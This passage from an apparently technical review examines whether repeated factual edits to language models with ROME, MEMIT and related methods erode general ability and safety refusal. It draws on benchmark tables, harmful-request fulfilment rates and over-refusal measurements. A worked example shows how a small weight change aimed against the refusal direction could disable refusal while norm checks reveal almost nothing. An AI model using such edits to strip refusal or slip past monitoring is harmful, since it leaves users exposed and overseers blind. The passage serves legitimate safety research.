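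| Llama-2-7B | PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEND | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 45.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 44.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | – |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | PMET | 62.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 0 | – |

Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer produces a readable answer. KN reduced Llama-2-7B's score to zero within ten edits. MEMIT caused collapse between 100 and 500 edits, which roughly agrees with the norm-anchor paper, where Llama-3-8B withstood 400 edits. Scores for arithmetic, reasoning and common sense fell at about the same time as MMLU scores.

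On an arithmetic problem whose answer is 366, Llama-2-7B answered 9 after 50 ROME edits and 306 after 50 MEMIT edits, both in fluent English. After 100 ROME edits, it gave no usable answer. Li and colleagues also made 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, after which the models returned only empty text or random characters. They call this the muting effect.

The comparison focuses on general ability and does not report how many edits held, so an editor such as MEND could have preserved the model by changing its weights very little. Li and colleagues used the EasyEdit library, so the fault in the original ROME code may have contributed to the ROME results. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, also scored zero on Llama-2-7B after 100 edits, so a zero doesn't always indicate damaged weights.

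Li and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly than base models. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-chat's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 20.3% to 18.5%, while the base model's fell from 14.4% to 9.9%. But with Mistral, the instruction-tuned version had collapsed after the same number of edits and the base version had not.

Li and colleagues may also have mistakenly used the base model for some of their chat results. Llama-2-chat's arithmetic score drops from 20.3% to 15.3% after a single ROME edit, exactly the base model's score after one edit. The two models' other ROME scores are also nearly identical, as are many of their PMET scores.

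They also conclude that editing harms larger models less. The superposition account predicts this within a model family, but the Pythia results do not improve steadily with size. After ten ROME edits, the MMLU score was zero for the two smallest models, about 25 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 23 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and only 2 to 3 for the two largest. The unedited models all scored near chance, so the test measures little beyond whether a model can still produce an answer.

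### What the safety scores measure

For safety, Li and colleagues used two tests. ToxiGen asks the model to classify statements as hateful or harmless, and TruthfulQA asks it to choose the true answer to questions that people often get wrong. The results for ROME and MEMIT were:

| Model | Editor | TruthfulQA, unedited | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | ToxiGen, unedited | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
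|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 25.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 25.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ROME | 30.2 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 28.2 | 27.4 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 56.7 |
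| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 28.2 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ROME | 39.2 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 39.2 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 23.5 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

Neither test measures refusal. A model could recognize every hateful statement in ToxiGen and still write such statements on request.

Safety scores can also rise when a model breaks. Between 50 and 100 ROME edits, both scores rose for all four models, although by then the two base models scored about zero on MMLU. Li and colleagues suggest that such rises reflect severe disruption of the model's knowledge. The two tests compare the probabilities of given answers, so even a model that cannot write a sentence gets a score, as it does on CounterFact.

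ToxiGen is particularly uninformative here. Many of the collapsed models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These add up to 100%, as expected if each model gave every statement the same label. All four unedited models scored below 56.67%, the score a model would get by always giving the more common label.

TruthfulQA is somewhat more useful. Collapsed models often scored about 23.5%, so Llama-2-7B's score of 25.2% had little room to fall, but the chat models started higher. After 20 edits with ROME or MEMIT, no model's score had dropped by more than 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error for a test of 817 questions. After 50 ROME edits, Mistral-7B-Instruct had fallen from 39.2% to 26.4%, close to a collapsed model's score, although it still scored 41.2% on MMLU, down from 53.5%.

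This last result is the best sign in the study that trained behaviour can fail before general knowledge does. It supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that dozens of edits can compromise safety, but only if truthfulness counts as safety. They don't report weight norms, so the result can't show whether norm growth caused the failure.

### Harmful answers after ROME edits

A more direct measure is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, compared this share for Llama-2-7B-chat before and after ROME editing. GPT-4 judged whether each answer raised ethical concerns, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in more than 93% of the cases checked. The share of harmful answers, in percent, was:

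| Set of requests | Unedited | Edited with ROME |
|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| HarmEval | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| DangerousQA | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 24.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues' results are mixed, although they present editing as a threat to safety. Harmful answers became more common on three of the six sets and less common on the other three. The rise on NicheHazardQA and the even larger fall on HEx-PHI are both too large to be sampling error. The rise on HarmEval is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives 21.6% for the unedited model, which would make the change a fall.

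Editing could lead to harmful answers in two ways. First, a new fact about a dangerous subject changes the output for that subject's key, and the model may then answer related questions more readily because their keys overlap. A single edit is enough for this. Second, thousands of harmless edits could gradually disturb the vectors on which refusal depends. Norm control could help with the second problem but would do little to prevent the first.

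The comparison by Banerjee and colleagues provides little evidence about accumulation, since the main text does not give the number of edits or report results at successive points in a sequence. The large rise on NicheHazardQA may come from the content of the edits. That dataset and most of the editing settings come from Hazra and colleagues (2024), so the edited facts may have covered subjects similar to those in the dataset. Applying the same number of edits about harmless subjects would separate the effect of the edits' content from the effect of editing itself.

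The damage may be partly reversible without further changes to the weights. Banerjee and colleagues' method, SafeInfer, adjusts the model's activations and word choice while it writes an answer. With SafeInfer, the edited model gave no harmful answers on four of the six sets, while 3.2% and 6.3% of its answers were harmful on the other two. The unedited model refused slightly more harmless requests with SafeInfer (20.1%) than without it (17.8%).

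### Why norm control might preserve refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and carry that information through the residual stream to the layers that produce the answer. If edited blocks dominate the stream, normalization shrinks this signal along with everything else. Norm control should prevent this, just as it preserves the signals needed for other tasks.

For example, suppose the residual stream has length 100 and a harmful request gives it a component of 10 along one direction. Suppose also that the model refuses if this component is above 6 after the stream is normalized to length 100. If editing adds a perpendicular vector of length 200, the stream's length becomes 224. Normalization then reduces the component from 10 to 4.5, so the model no longer refuses.

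Measurements of activations fit this argument. ENCORE kept the edited layers' share of the output close to its original value, and NAS kept activations close to those of the unedited model. But both groups measured this on ordinary text, so we don't know whether activations for harmful requests stayed equally close.

The location of refusal in the model may also protect it. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) strengthened refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with rank-one changes to selected parts of the model, mostly a small number of attention heads. Locate-and-edit methods change feed-forward matrices, so they leave the weights of these heads intact. They can still change the inputs to later heads, because those inputs include the outputs of the edited layers.

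### Why refusal could fail before other abilities

The main argument against relying on norm control is that refusal may depend on very little of the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls most refusal in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later studies dispute that one direction is enough and describe several directions or a more distributed pattern. Even a few directions would be a tiny part of a stream with thousands of dimensions.

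In the example above, a change of length 5 pointing directly against the refusal direction would reduce the component from 10 to 5, and the model would comply. The stream's length would fall by only 0.4%, so measuring norms would reveal almost nothing. A change of the same length in a random direction would be harmless, because in Llama-3-8B, where the stream has 4,096 dimensions, its component along the refusal direction would typically be about 5/64, or 0.08. The danger therefore depends on whether edits consistently push against refusal.

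Edits might affect when a model refuses, because every edit makes it give a definite answer about a subject, and models also have to decide whether they know enough to answer at all. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one the model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each.

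The two kinds of refusal correspond to similar directions in activation space in all six models tested. Each direction is the average difference between the activations for prompts the model should decline and those for their answerable versions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most, which lay between a quarter and half of the way through the network. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, so its changes enter the residual stream before this region or at its start.

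If edits shift the residual stream away from "I don't know", they could also weaken safety refusals. Small shifts would add up if they had a common direction, like the one *More Edits, More Stable* describes for gradient-based updates. None of these studies measured whether factual edits move the stream in this way.

Another result from Son and colleagues suggests that a change specific to knowledge refusals might have little influence on safety. They trained simple classifiers to separate one kind of refusal from its answerable versions, then tested them on the other kind. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%.

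The steering experiments by Sun and colleagues also show that refusal and general ability can change separately. They tested refusal with disguised harmful requests, and general ability with arithmetic, programming and common-sense questions. At equal general ability, their edits improved safety by 17.2% over the best competing method, which changes activations while the model runs. A test of general ability could easily miss a drop in safety too. However, they chose their edits to affect refusal, so the experiments don't show that factual edits would affect it by accident.

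### Harmful requests and the preserved keys

The keys that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit preserve come from Wikipedia text, which contains few requests for help with a crime and none in chat format. Harmful requests may produce keys with components in directions that are rare among the Wikipedia keys. The preservation term would then give little weight to changes in the outputs for those requests.

This could make AlphaEdit riskier for refusal than its other results suggest, because it writes in directions that the Wikipedia keys do not use. If harmful requests use some of those directions, AlphaEdit would protect factual knowledge partly by weakening refusal. Adding NAS would not change those directions.

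ENCORE's norm penalty could have the opposite effect, because it acts mainly in directions where ordinary keys have small components. If keys from harmful requests have large components in these directions, the penalty would protect refusal better than MEMIT's preservation term does. Neither prediction has been tested.

### Safety loss in sequential fine-tuning

The closest comparison comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained chat models on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They then measured the share of 240 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. They measured over-refusal with two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and the more difficult OR-Bench-hard.

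Fine-tuning on the tasks alone made both main models less safe in all six task orders. On average, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither model had collapsed, and Mistral's score for code, for example, rose from 9.8 to about 54. Safety can therefore decline while a model improves at its tasks, and checking for the usual signs of collapse would not detect the decline.

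Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also mixed 500 safety examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones) into the training data for each task. In one method, the model learned from these examples to produce a supplied safe answer. In the other, called distillation, it learned to match the original model's probabilities. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning.

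| Model | Training | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | XSTest refused (%) | OR-Bench-hard refused (%) | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 1 |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.737 |
| Mistral | With safe answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 0.718 |
| Mistral | With distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3 | None | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 | 1 |
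| Llama-3 | Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 0.891 |
| Llama-3 | With safe answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 0.827 |
| Llama-3 | With distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 | 0.995 |

Distillation largely kept the original level of safety, which supports staying close to the original model. It resembles MEMIT's preservation term but used harmful requests instead of Wikipedia text, so the result is better evidence for preserving outputs on relevant prompts than for limiting weight changes in general.

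A model that stays close to the original also keeps the original's faults. After distillation, Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama-3 still refused about three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Norm control has the same limit, because at best it preserves the safety behaviour the model had before editing.

The refusal direction was a poor guide to behaviour. Mistral fulfilled 69.6% of harmful requests after training on the tasks alone and 1.0% after training with safe answers, although the direction rotated by almost the same amount in both cases. In Llama-3, blocking the direction removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after training with safe answers, so the model trained with safe answers no longer relied much on it. Measurements inside an edited model therefore can't replace tests with actual requests.

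These results apply only loosely to locate-and-edit methods. The fine-tuning used 15,000 examples and changed attention matrices throughout the model, whereas a locate-and-edit method changes a few feed-forward matrices to insert specific facts. The results show that repeated harmless updates can weaken refusal without collapse, but they do not establish that factual edits have this effect.

### A direct test of norm control

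The results discussed here do not include a comparison of refusal after the same edits with and without norm control. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would write a long list of harmless facts into a chat model with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, then repeat the same edits in the same order with NAS added. A version of MEMIT with ENCORE's penalty would show whether the form of norm control matters. Using only harmless facts would rule out harmful content in the edits as the cause of any change in refusal.

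The choice of model affects what the test can detect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fulfilled few harmful requests before fine-tuning, so a loss of refusal would be easy to see. Mistral-7B-Instruct already fulfilled about half, which leaves less room to detect a loss of refusal but more to detect a gain. Each test should also use several edit orders, because in the fine-tuning study, changing only the task order raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 fulfilled at the end from 19.6% to 52.1%.

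At each checkpoint, the researchers would need to measure:

- **Refusal of harmful requests**, with separate counts for refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text. A model that returns empty text gives no harmful answers, so a simple count of harmful answers would make it look perfectly safe.
- **Over-refusal**, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything would also look safe otherwise.
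- **Coherence and general ability**, to show whether refusal fails before the model collapses or along with it.
- **Edit success**, because an editor that writes nothing would preserve refusal completely.
- **Norm ratio and drift** for every edited matrix, since a matrix can move a long way without growing.

The checkpoints should be close together early in the run, because MEMIT can collapse a model within a few hundred single-fact edits. Testing every 50 edits would give several measurements before that point. With 240 requests, a rise in harmful answers from 6% to 12% would be only slightly more than twice its standard error, so detecting smaller changes would take more requests or repeated runs.

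If refusal and coherence declined together, and only when the norm grew, norm control would probably protect refusal by preventing general collapse. If refusal declined equally with and without NAS while the model stayed coherent, norm control would not be enough. If refusal still declined with NAS, but more slowly, the result would be harder to interpret, because NAS also reduces the disturbance to other outputs.

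Two further runs would help with that case. The first would use MOSE, which keeps the norm constant but allows drift, so a loss of refusal could not come from norm growth. The second would add keys from harmful requests to the set that MEMIT preserves. If this protected refusal when NAS alone did not, the main problem would be the choice of preserved keys rather than the size of the weights.
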